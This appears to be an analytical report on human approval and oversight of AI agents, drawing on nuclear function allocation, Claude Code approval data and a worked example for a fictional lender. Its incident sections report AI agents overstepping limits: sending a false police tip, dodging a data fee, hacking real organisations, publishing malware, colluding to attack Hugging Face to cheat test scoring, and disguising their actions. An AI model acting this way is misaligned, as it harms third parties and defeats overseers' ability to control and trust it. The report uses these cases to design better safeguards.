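In two accidents with older automation, people had too little time to decide or missed the signal. In the first, on 23 March 2003 during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

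The board also found that training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters for checking the classification. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. But they believed a missile was heading for them, so waiting seemed unsafe.

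On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operating method was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That method might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. Without those changes, another operator with the same display and the same minute to decide could easily have made the same mistake.

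Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost money even though its staff had many minutes to respond to a software failure. According to an October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, Knight was introducing new trading software on 1 August 2012, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server ran old code, which kept sending orders after it should have stopped.

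While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It traded 397 million shares, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

No employee could have approved 1,500 orders a second, but the time margin was positive before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8 a.m., Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, which gave them almost an hour and a half to investigate. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff did not act on them.

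A preset limit could also have helped. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would block new orders. If the positions had grown at their average rate, the account would have reached the limit in about a second. Stopping the orders then would still have left the firm with shares to sell, but far fewer.

Knight's software followed fixed rules, but a case from September 2025 involved an AI agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers, whom the company linked to the Chinese state, used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. At the peak of the attack, it made thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace that Anthropic says human hackers could not have matched.

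An agent that makes two requests a second makes 7,200 an hour, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 20 hours to read them. By Anthropic's account, the hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, such as before Claude moved from exploring a network to breaking into it, or before it took data out. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A company has a duty of care that criminals lack, but if it supervises an agent this fast, it will probably also have to choose a few steps to review.

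### The hours that approval takes

Most offices do not deal with systems as fast as Knight's, but approval can still take more hours than their staff have. Suppose an AI takes 2,000 actions a day and a careful review takes 3 minutes. Reviewing every action would take 100 hours a day, which requires 15 reviewers working seven hours each. A single reviewer could carefully review only 140 actions a day, or would have to decide each of the 2,000 in under 13 seconds.

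A company can reduce review hours by reviewing a random sample of actions, approving similar actions in batches, or reviewing only actions above some threshold. The figures below are illustrative.

| Method | Daily review | Hours | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action | 2,000 actions at 3 minutes | 100 | Nothing, if reviewers keep up the same care |
| Random sample of 5% | 100 actions at 3 minutes | 5 | Any chance to stop errors in the other 95% |
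| Batches of 20 | 100 batches at 6 minutes | 10 | Close attention to each action |
| Threshold that selects 8% | 160 actions at 3 minutes | 8 | Review of everything below the threshold |
| Threshold plus 2% of the rest | About 197 actions at 3 minutes | About 10 | Approval of most small actions |

Sampling is a good way to measure how often the AI goes wrong, but it prevents little harm. If 20 of the 2,000 daily actions are wrong, a 5% sample will contain one of them on average. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong actions in the sample would stop about three of the 100 errors made in a five-day week. That may be acceptable if the company can correct the rest later, but it would be a bad way to supervise an agent that deletes records.

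Batching works best when the actions are nearly identical. A clerk could sensibly approve 20 monthly rent payments together after checking that no amounts or accounts had changed. If the batch mixes unrelated invoices, the clerk has 18 seconds to check each one, and a single click can approve a forgery along with 19 genuine payments. Batching also delays the first payment until the last one arrives.

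With a threshold, people review the payments where a single mistake would cost the most, but a forger can stay below it. If the clerk reviews only payments above $5,000, the forger can split an $80,000 fraud into 17 smaller invoices. In response, the company can total the payments to each supplier and hold them once the total passes a limit. Small errors can also add up without fraud, for example if the AI overpays every supplier by 2%. Reviewing a small random sample of payments as well would take about two more hours a day and give the company a chance of finding such errors.

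Daily averages also don't show busy periods. Fifteen reviewers can handle 300 actions an hour, but if 500 arrive together at 9 a.m., the last one will not get a decision until 10:40. When calculating a time margin, the time required should include this wait, because a 3-minute review can't prevent harm that occurs after 30 minutes if the case is still in the queue.

### When control passes from machine to person

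If the AI does most of the work alone, a person may have to take over when it fails, and the handover can itself cause an accident. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) argues that reactor designers should not adopt high levels of automation until they can show that the risk of handover is acceptable in both directions. It cites a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, in which the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control was not completed properly and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

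That incident supports their argument better than the source they cite for calling the handover "highly risky". Judging by its title, that source is about the danger of a catastrophic takeover by language models, which is a different subject. Their own analysis does not measure the risk of the handover either. They used a standard method for finding hazards, in which analysts consider how each control action could go wrong, for example by happening too late or not at all.

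The resulting list is still useful to anyone designing a handover:

- The machine does not recognise its own failure, or asks for help too late.
- The person is not watching for the conditions that call for a takeover.
- The person takes over before understanding the current situation.
- The person starts the takeover but does not finish it.
- The person takes control during a phase that only the machine can handle safely.

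Mascherona and colleagues trace these failures to causes such as faulty sensors, gaps in the AI's training data, poor displays, and people who trust the automation too much or too little. They propose structured handovers with backups, and better operator training. They have not tested these measures on a plant, and suggest automatic reactor start-up as a first case. A separate NRC report warns that failing digital controls can also affect operators' performance, so an operator may have to take over with faulty displays.

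ONR advises that automation should not fail silently and, where practicable, should leave operators enough time to respond to a failure. An operator who takes over has to find out what the machine was doing when it failed, which parts still work and whether the cause of the failure is still present. The time required includes the time to find this out as well as the time for any repair.

Suppose an agent in the payments office stops after working through 237 of 400 invoices. Before the clerk can continue, somebody has to find out which payments the bank has accepted, which suppliers the agent has emailed and whether it was halfway through changing an account number. The agent can write a summary, but the fault that stopped it may also have made the summary wrong, so the clerk should compare it with the bank's records.

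The company can test this handover by stopping the agent without warning on a test system, giving the clerk the usual screens and timing how long the clerk takes to list the payments already sent. If that takes 40 minutes and the first duplicate payment would leave the bank after 15, the clerk cannot safely take over while the process is running. The bank connection should then close automatically whenever the agent stops, so that no more payments go out until the clerk has finished the list.

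## Records of AI agents at work and tasks nobody listed in advance

The company whose agent stops after invoice 237 knew what job the agent was doing, so it could list "pay genuine invoices on time", consider what might go wrong and time how long the clerk takes to take over. General-purpose agents also do things that nobody thought to list, and the nuclear procedure has no step for those.

### What a function list provides

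A nuclear panel starts with a list of functions and the states in which the plant must perform them, such as normal operation, a fire or a radiation leak. It can also draw on experience with similar plants. The panel needs this material before it can place anything on the decision matrix.

Only the top of an agent's function list is easy to write. The company knows it wants suppliers paid, but the agent chooses the steps while it works. If an invoice will not open, the agent might write to the supplier, look for a copy in another employee's mailbox, or download a program that repairs damaged files. These functions carry different risks, and whoever wrote the approval rule may not have thought of any of them. The states are also hard to list, because the agent must handle whatever is in the mailbox, including emails from people trying to mislead it. Experience with an earlier system helps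 less than it does for reactors, since the developer may replace the model within months.

Listing an agent's tools is easier than listing its tasks. A list of tools works well for an agent that can only read a folder of invoices and draft payments. But many agents have a web browser or a command line, and either one lets an agent do almost anything.

Nuclear designers also face unforeseen events, so the IAEA assigns extreme accidents to people. The equivalent rule for an agent would require human approval for every action not on the list. Since agents take unlisted actions all day, people would constantly get approval requests.

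### What users of a coding agent approve

Anthropic originally set up Claude Code, its agent for writing software, in roughly this way. The tool asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Reports on that post, from March 2026, said that users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the share at 97%.

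| What users did | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Approved a request to take a single action | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Wrote a rule letting some commands run without a request (June 2026) | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Ever switched off requests, or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |
| Started with requests switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

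Many of the users' rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that being tired of the requests had been pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, looked at how people's habits change with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40% for people who had used the tool at least 750 times. Those people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

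Experienced users therefore seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. They may not be watching more closely, however, because someone who has switched off approval requests can no longer stop a bad action by rejecting it and has to interrupt instead. According to the study's text, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), some of the change may also come from people adjusting the default settings to their taste. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and newcomers may never behave like them.

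The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. An approval rule based on the typical turn would fit these long turns badly, and they give an agent the most time to do something unexpected.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

An auditor can't tell from a 97% approval rate alone how well users oversaw the agent, because the rejected 3% could be exactly the bad requests or a random selection. The auditor would also need to know which requests were bad. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading, but accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

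The company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The later rate is only slightly above the 3% of all requests that ordinary users reject, though the two groups may not be comparable.

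Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding a person might help more if they saw only a few doubtful commands and so read them more carefully.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The post also omits the classifier's false rejection rate. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. These figures are harder to interpret than the experiment's because people chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval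 for their riskiest work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agent run for longer, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be valuable.

In August the company made the classifier the default on most of its individual and team plans. In function allocation terms, it moved most approvals from people to a machine because the machine had performed better. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

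OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode in which software reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material the agents read. With the classifier on, three Claude models each faced 720 attacks and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's review mode. The test left out the protections in both companies' browser tools and did not measure how often Codex users approve requests. OpenAI has since updated its review mode.

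The 39% rejection rate for plans may be the most useful figure for anyone writing an approval rule, because it suggests that people think harder about what an agent intends to do than about each command. It is not a detection rate, since people may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

Approval of a plan does not cover steps that the agent invents later. In a case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. Anyone who had approved saving the report to the internal drive would not have agreed to publishing it.

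### Incidents in 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through the Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police.

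Nobody could have listed the functions in advance, because the model's task was to invent them. Anthropic had instead listed forbidden actions, but the list didn't cover submitting a tip through a form. An approval rule for purchases and log-ins wouldn't have covered it either. A rule for all forms would have required approval for the tip, but also for every search box and newsletter sign-up.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases from its tests and everyday work. In one, a model working on a statistics project got data from a state agency without paying the required fee. A function list could easily have included "Query the agency's database." A rule requiring approval for purchases would have covered paying the fee, but not avoiding it. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

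More serious incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In July, Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into three real organisations during such tests, and it later found a fourth incident. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. One model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records.

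Any function list for these tests would have included breaking into a computer, because that was the assignment. But nobody had planned for the test being connected to the real internet. A nuclear analyst would probably have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, so this part of the method does apply here. Requiring approval for each break-in would have made the test pointless, since the model was supposed to work alone for many hours. But an alarm for any contact with an outside address would have interrupted almost no legitimate work, because there should have been no such contact. According to Anthropic, none of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

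That alarm would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given a model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Outside contact was normal in these runs, so a rule would have had to distinguish permitted contact from unpermitted contact.

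In the largest incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another during a hacking test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

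A function list for that test would not have included talking to other agents or attacking another company. A rule requiring approval for attacks outside the test would have covered the break-in. But the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, so a rule that relied on them to stop and ask for approval would probably have failed.

Several of these cases began with a task that the agent could not complete. Many of the OpenAI agents had assignments that were unintentionally impossible. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it ought to stop. Designers can list "stop and report when the task cannot be done" as a function without knowing what the task will be. The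 US directive on autonomous weapons already includes a version of this function.

### Classifying actions by their properties

If designers cannot list an agent's tasks in advance, they can still decide which kinds of action need approval, based on the action's properties, regardless of the task.

| Property | Question | An action in the payments office that would need approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
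| Reversibility | Can somebody undo it, and how soon? | Permanently deleting a supplier's records |
| People affected | Does it affect anyone who did not ask for it? | Telling a supplier that its contract has ended |
| Authority | Did somebody grant this access for this purpose? | Using a manager's login to raise a payment limit |
| Scope | Is it part of the assigned task? | Searching employees' private mail for a missing invoice |

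The 1983 procedure does something similar, because its grounds for mandatory allocation include properties such as dangerous working conditions and the need for superhuman speed. A nuclear panel considers these properties during design, but an agent's actions have to be classified as they arise.

The classifier in Claude Code is a working example. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. The classifier should never allow some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode that uses the classifier or run the command personally.

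The classifier also checks authority. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to give a person read access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. The classifier detected that the role exceeded the request. A function list might well have included "set up billing access" and allowed the action.

Classifying actions by their properties would probably have caught the false police tip, since the message went to strangers and could have wasted their time. It would also have covered the unpaid fee, because nobody had given the model permission to use the data for free. This approach would have worked better than a list of functions or forbidden actions, as long as something classified the actions correctly.

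### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Other schemes classify the agent as a whole. Adelard's four levels describe what an AI may do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | The user is | In the payments office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An operator | The clerk does the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | A collaborator | The clerk and the agent plan and share the work |
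| 3 | A consultant | The agent leads, and asks the clerk for advice and preferences |
| 4 | An approver | The agent works alone, and asks about risky steps or when it is stuck |
| 5 | An observer | The agent works alone while the clerk can watch and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the model's capability, so a company could run a very capable model at level 1. This fits the nuclear method, in which a machine's ability to do a job is only one reason to give it the job. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates stating how autonomously an agent may operate.

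A level is a convenient summary for a buyer or regulator, but it cannot replace an approval rule. At level 4, somebody still has to decide which steps are risky enough to need approval, and they need either a function list or a classification by properties to do it. One agent may also need different levels for different actions. The payments agent can safely search old invoices at level 5, but the company may want to keep bank detail changes at level 1.

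Users can also change the level themselves. Claude Code users can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests off. A certificate that described only the default settings would be wrong for those sessions. The certificate would have to cover the highest level a user can select, or the employer would have to lock the setting.

### Misclassified actions

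Classifying an action is itself a function that somebody has to allocate. A person cannot classify thousands of actions a day, so the job normally has to go to a machine. By British nuclear standards, the company would then need evidence that the machine can do it.

The agent itself is a poor choice for the job. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model misjudged the scope of the exercise. SecurityWeek reports that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1%. The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face continued even though they had judged the scope correctly.

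A separate classifier is better, but the one in Claude Code still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If an agent attempted two such commands a day, the classifier would miss about one each working week. Apollo Research, a safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier. Anthropic's improvements reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%, but these rates do not apply to ordinary work.

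Anthropic later checked whether its safeguards would have stopped three of the hacking incidents. Claude Code's classifier would have blocked two. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the malicious package case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A reviewer who sees only the agent's explanation could make the same mistake, so the evidence for an action's properties should come from another source, such as a network log showing that an address is real.

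Some properties also depend on the circumstances. Sending code to a company's private store is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may leak it. Anthropic therefore made its classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Reversibility can be even harder to judge. Police could delete a false murder tip from their database in seconds, but if detectives had acted on it first, nobody could have recovered their time or undone the family's distress.

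### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A rule applied to each action separately can allow every step of something harmful. Suppose a forger posing as a supplier emails the payments office to say that the supplier's phone number has changed. The agent updates the number, which is an ordinary, reversible part of its job. A week later the forger sends an invoice with a new bank account. The payment needs approval, so the clerk rightly phones the supplier on the number on file, but the call reaches the forger.

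The OpenAI agents' messages had a similar effect on a larger scale. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, about 60 for each agent that took part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together achieved goals they could not have achieved alone. Most of the messages would probably have looked unimportant to someone reading them one at a time.

Designers can guard against some of these combinations. The payments office could prevent an agent that edits contact details from also drafting payments, or hold every payment to a supplier for ten days after its details change. Running totals, which help against split invoices, also work for the number of records deleted or messages sent. Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks per session is a running total too, but it counts only the actions the classifier stopped, so a series of actions that each look harmless would never reach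 it.

All these measures require somebody to think of the harmful combination first, so classification by properties still depends on a function list, though less heavily. It works best if the company also lists the few outcomes it most wants to prevent, such as paying a forger, and works backwards to the steps that could produce them. That list is much shorter than a list of everything an agent might do.

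### What the records leave out

Companies can report only the incidents they find. Anthropic found the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police learned of it only when the company told them in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the delay. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

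Even a deliberate search can miss an incident. Anthropic found its first three hacking incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. It missed a fourth because the search left out the set of transcripts containing it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring about those transcripts, but the scan did not cover other companies or everything that customers do with the models.

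The transcripts may also be wrong. In about 7% of those Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had at some point disguised what it was doing. The examples they found were small, but they could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. The three investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

By October the White House was requiring AI companies to report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). This requirement should reveal more cases, but companies can report only the incidents they notice.

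The number of known incidents is a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The UK institute's high rate, nine runs in 43, came from testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts is far lower, but most of those transcripts came from settings where the model may have had no chance to reach an outside system. A payments office cannot use either rate to estimate its own risk.

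It is also hard to tell what a different rule would have changed. Anthropic partly addressed this by restarting its models from points in the original transcripts and altering what they saw. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, the model that had attacked the company with the matching name did so much less often. The model that had published the malicious package mostly carried on until it had unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet. A third model had stopped by itself in the real incident but kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

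These reruns test how a model responds to different information. To find out whether an approval rule would have worked, researchers would also have to ask people to approve or reject the recorded actions, mixed with the routine requests that surrounded them. A person shown only the false murder tip would almost certainly reject it, but might approve it after an afternoon of reviewing requests to fill in search boxes and sign up for newsletters.

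## A worked allocation for an AI agent

Suppose an online lender uses an AI agent to run its computer systems. The agent reads system logs, defends against intruders, installs software changes, deletes old customer records and processes loan applications. The lender is fictional, and its figures are illustrative.

A small panel applies the nuclear questions to six items and records its answers in a table, along with the evidence the lender needs. The sixth item is any kind of action not on the list.

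| Function | Mandatory party | Feasible? | Preferred party | Remaining human role | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read logs | Machine, because of the volume | Yes | Already settled | Investigate what the agent flags, and read a sample of the rest | Share of planted faults that the agent flags |
| Block a suspected intrusion within seconds | Machine, because of the speed | Yes, for short blocks | Already settled | Set limits beforehand, and lift wrong blocks | Trials on recorded attacks and on normal traffic |
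| Install a software change | Neither | Yes, for both | Shared | Approve changes to critical systems | Trials with planted faults, at the normal pace |
| Permanently delete customer records | Person, under company policy | No, not as the policy is written | None until the panel redesigns the function | Approve each month's batch, after the redesign | Trials of the program that checks the records |
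| Refuse a loan | Person, under company policy | Yes, with three loan officers | Already settled | Decide every refusal | Trials on old applications, with timings |
| Any other action | Unknown until the agent proposes it | Unknown | Depends on the action's properties | Decide on the actions that a separate program holds | Trials with actions that nobody listed |

The lender's systems write 2 million log lines a day. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than 23 days to read them. The panel therefore assigns log reading to the agent, but has engineers read a small sample each morning so that they still know what normal logs look like.

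An intruder could start copying data within ten seconds, and a security analyst needs about four minutes to judge an alarm, so the time margin is nearly minus four minutes. The agent may therefore block an account or address for up to 30 minutes without human approval. It may keep at most 50 blocks in force at once, because mistakenly blocking thousands of customers could do more damage than the intruder.

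For software changes, the panel splits the function between the agent and an engineer. The agent builds, tests and installs each change, because it does this work faster and more consistently than an engineer. An engineer decides whether a change to a critical system should go live, since that can depend on things the agent may not know, such as a sales campaign starting the next day. The decision matrix suggests this split but can't show whether the approval is worth the engineer's time.

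The lender requires a loan officer to decide every refusal, partly for legal reasons. The agent approves the clear cases and passes about 60 applications a day to the officers, with the documents in order but no recommendation. At 20 minutes each, these take 20 hours, just under the 21 hours available from three officers working seven hours each.

The panel doesn't expect the agent to save much of the officers' time. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. When a tool gave no confidence level for its answers, a person had to check all of its output. When it gave a confidence level and cited its sources, a person had to check 49%. Ahuja concludes that such tools are worthwhile when checking takes much less effort than doing the work, but not when it takes nearly as much effort as deciding, as it often does with loans.

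### An action nobody listed

One night a disk fills up, and the agent proposes to rent storage from an outside company and copy customer records there, which nobody on the panel had thought of.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how such gaps hold agents back. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities, so many agents never get past the experimental stage, or their owners restrict them to narrow tasks.

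*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a default that doesn't need a full list of actions. Some rules always block an action, others always allow it, and any action the rules don't cover goes to a person. The lender puts these rules in a program that the agent can't change. The program blocks anything that would send customer data outside the company, and allows actions that only read data or that an engineer could undo within a minute. It holds every other action until an engineer approves or rejects it, and if nobody answers, the action doesn't happen.

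The program would therefore block the storage plan. Every month the panel applies the nuclear questions to the actions that the program held most often, so the list grows with experience. Without this step, the engineers would soon be flooded with requests, as users of coding agents are.

### A required person who cannot do the job

The lender's deletion policy requires a data officer to confirm, for every record, that the lender doesn't have to keep it for an open loan, complaint or court case. The lender deletes about 12,000 records a month. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 1,000 hours, but the lender's only data officer has 140 hours for them.

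A person must therefore perform the function, but no available person can, so the panel has to redesign it. The lender could hire seven more officers. The panel instead proposes four changes:

1. A conventional program checks every record against the lists of open loans, complaints and court cases.
2. The agent moves the records that pass into a locked store, from which the lender can restore them for 30 days.
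3. The data officer sees how many records the store holds, why each group is there and how the total compares with earlier months, and checks 100 records by hand.
4. Only the officer can start the final erasure, because the agent has no permission to erase anything.

If the officer doesn't answer, the records stay in the store and the request goes to a deputy. Keeping them indefinitely would be a poor default, because privacy law may require the lender to delete them.

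The officer's display describes the effect of the deletion, not the command that carries it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 31 involved approval requests that gave the user too little information. Some of these requests showed a short command that looked routine but ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

A sample of 100 records provides limited protection, even if it contains no errors. When a check of *n* independent cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) uses this "rule of three" to show how little a clean test proves. If all 100 records are correct, up to about 3% of the batch, or 360 records, could still be wrong. To show that the rate is below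 0.1%, the officer would need to check about 3,000 records without finding an error, which would take 250 hours.

The redesign therefore relies mainly on the program, so the lender needs evidence that it works. The officer watches for gross mistakes, such as a batch ten times the usual size. The lender also has to rewrite its policy, because nobody now confirms every record by hand. If a law had required that confirmation, the panel could not have made this change, and the lender would have had to hire the officers or delete fewer records.

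### What an approval is worth

Pulliam and colleagues do not have the panel test whether a particular approval is worth its cost. A simple formula can fill this gap. Prior approval pays when:

**p × d × L > cost of review + cost of wrongful refusals**

Here *p* is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, *d* is the approver's detection rate, and *L* is the average loss from a wrong action that goes ahead. The left side is the loss that approval prevents, averaged over all actions. The right side has to include wrongful refusals because otherwise the best approver would be one who refused everything.

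Suppose 0.5% of the agent's software changes are faulty, an engineer catches 40% of the faulty ones, and a fault in a critical system costs $50,000. Approval then saves 0.005 × 0.4 × $50,000, or $100 per change. A ten-minute review by an engineer who costs $60 an hour comes to $10. If the engineer refuses 5% of the correct changes, and each refusal causes $100 of delay, that adds about $5 per change.

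| Case | p | d | L | Approval saves | Approval costs | Does it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical system, attentive engineer | 0.5% | 40% | $50,000 | $100 | $15 | Yes |
| Critical system, overloaded engineer | 0.5% | 5% | $50,000 | $12.50 | $15 | No |
| Minor system, attentive engineer | 0.5% | 40% | $50 | $0.10 | $15 | No |

With these costs, approval for critical systems breaks even if the engineer catches about 6% of faults. If the engineer catches 40%, approval breaks even when a fault would cost $7,500.

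The idea behind the test is old. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule that a company should inspect either every incoming part or none. It should inspect them all if the fraction that are defective is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of missing a defect. In one example, a department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, and one transaction in 1,000 contains a mistake. Checking every transaction avoids an average of $0.50 in corrections per transaction, twice the cost of the check.

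Deming's rule assumes that the inspector finds every defect. If the store's inspector found only 40% of the mistakes, checking would save 20 cents per transaction, which is less than it costs. For AI approvals, the detection rate is often the least certain number, so leaving it out can reverse the decision about whether to require approval.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, included such errors in a criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion uses the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and how often failures occur. The lender's question is slightly different, because a machine already does the work and the lender is deciding whether to add a person.

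An approval can pass the test and still be a poor safeguard. An overloaded engineer might spend only four minutes on each change, cutting the total cost of approval to $9. The approval would then again save more than it costs, by $3.50 per change, although 95% of the faulty changes would still go live. The lender should also compare approval with other ways to spend the money. If automatic tests cost $1 per change and stopped 60% of the faulty ones, they would save $150. An engineer who then caught 40% of the remaining faults would save another $40, but those faults would probably be harder to find.

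### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million as equal to a certain loss of $50. A lender with $20 million in reserves would survive only the $50 loss. The panel should first try to make losses impossible if they would ruin the company or couldn't be undone, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't reach. Lonkar similarly sets maximum rates for critical errors, and good average performance can't make up for exceeding them.

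The formula can also be wrong when errors are linked, because it counts each action separately. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake in five changes. If the engineer had an independent 60% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all five would be about 8%. But if the mistake looks equally harmless every time, that chance could be close to 60%.

Errors can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a simple cost model, which assumes that reviewers catch every error. In one illustration, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of reviewing it. Reviewing nothing would be cheapest if errors did not spread, but when the model includes spreading, the cheapest policy is to review about 92% of actions. The paper presents the model as conceptual and does not estimate it from data.

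The lender may not know *p*. If a new agent has installed 200 changes without a fault, the rule of three puts the error rate between zero and about 1.5%, so approval could be worth anything from nothing to $300 per change. Requiring approval at first makes sense, and the lender can reconsider once there is more evidence. Lonkar warns that similar cases are not independent evidence, so the lender learns much less from 200 nearly identical changes than from 200 varied ones.

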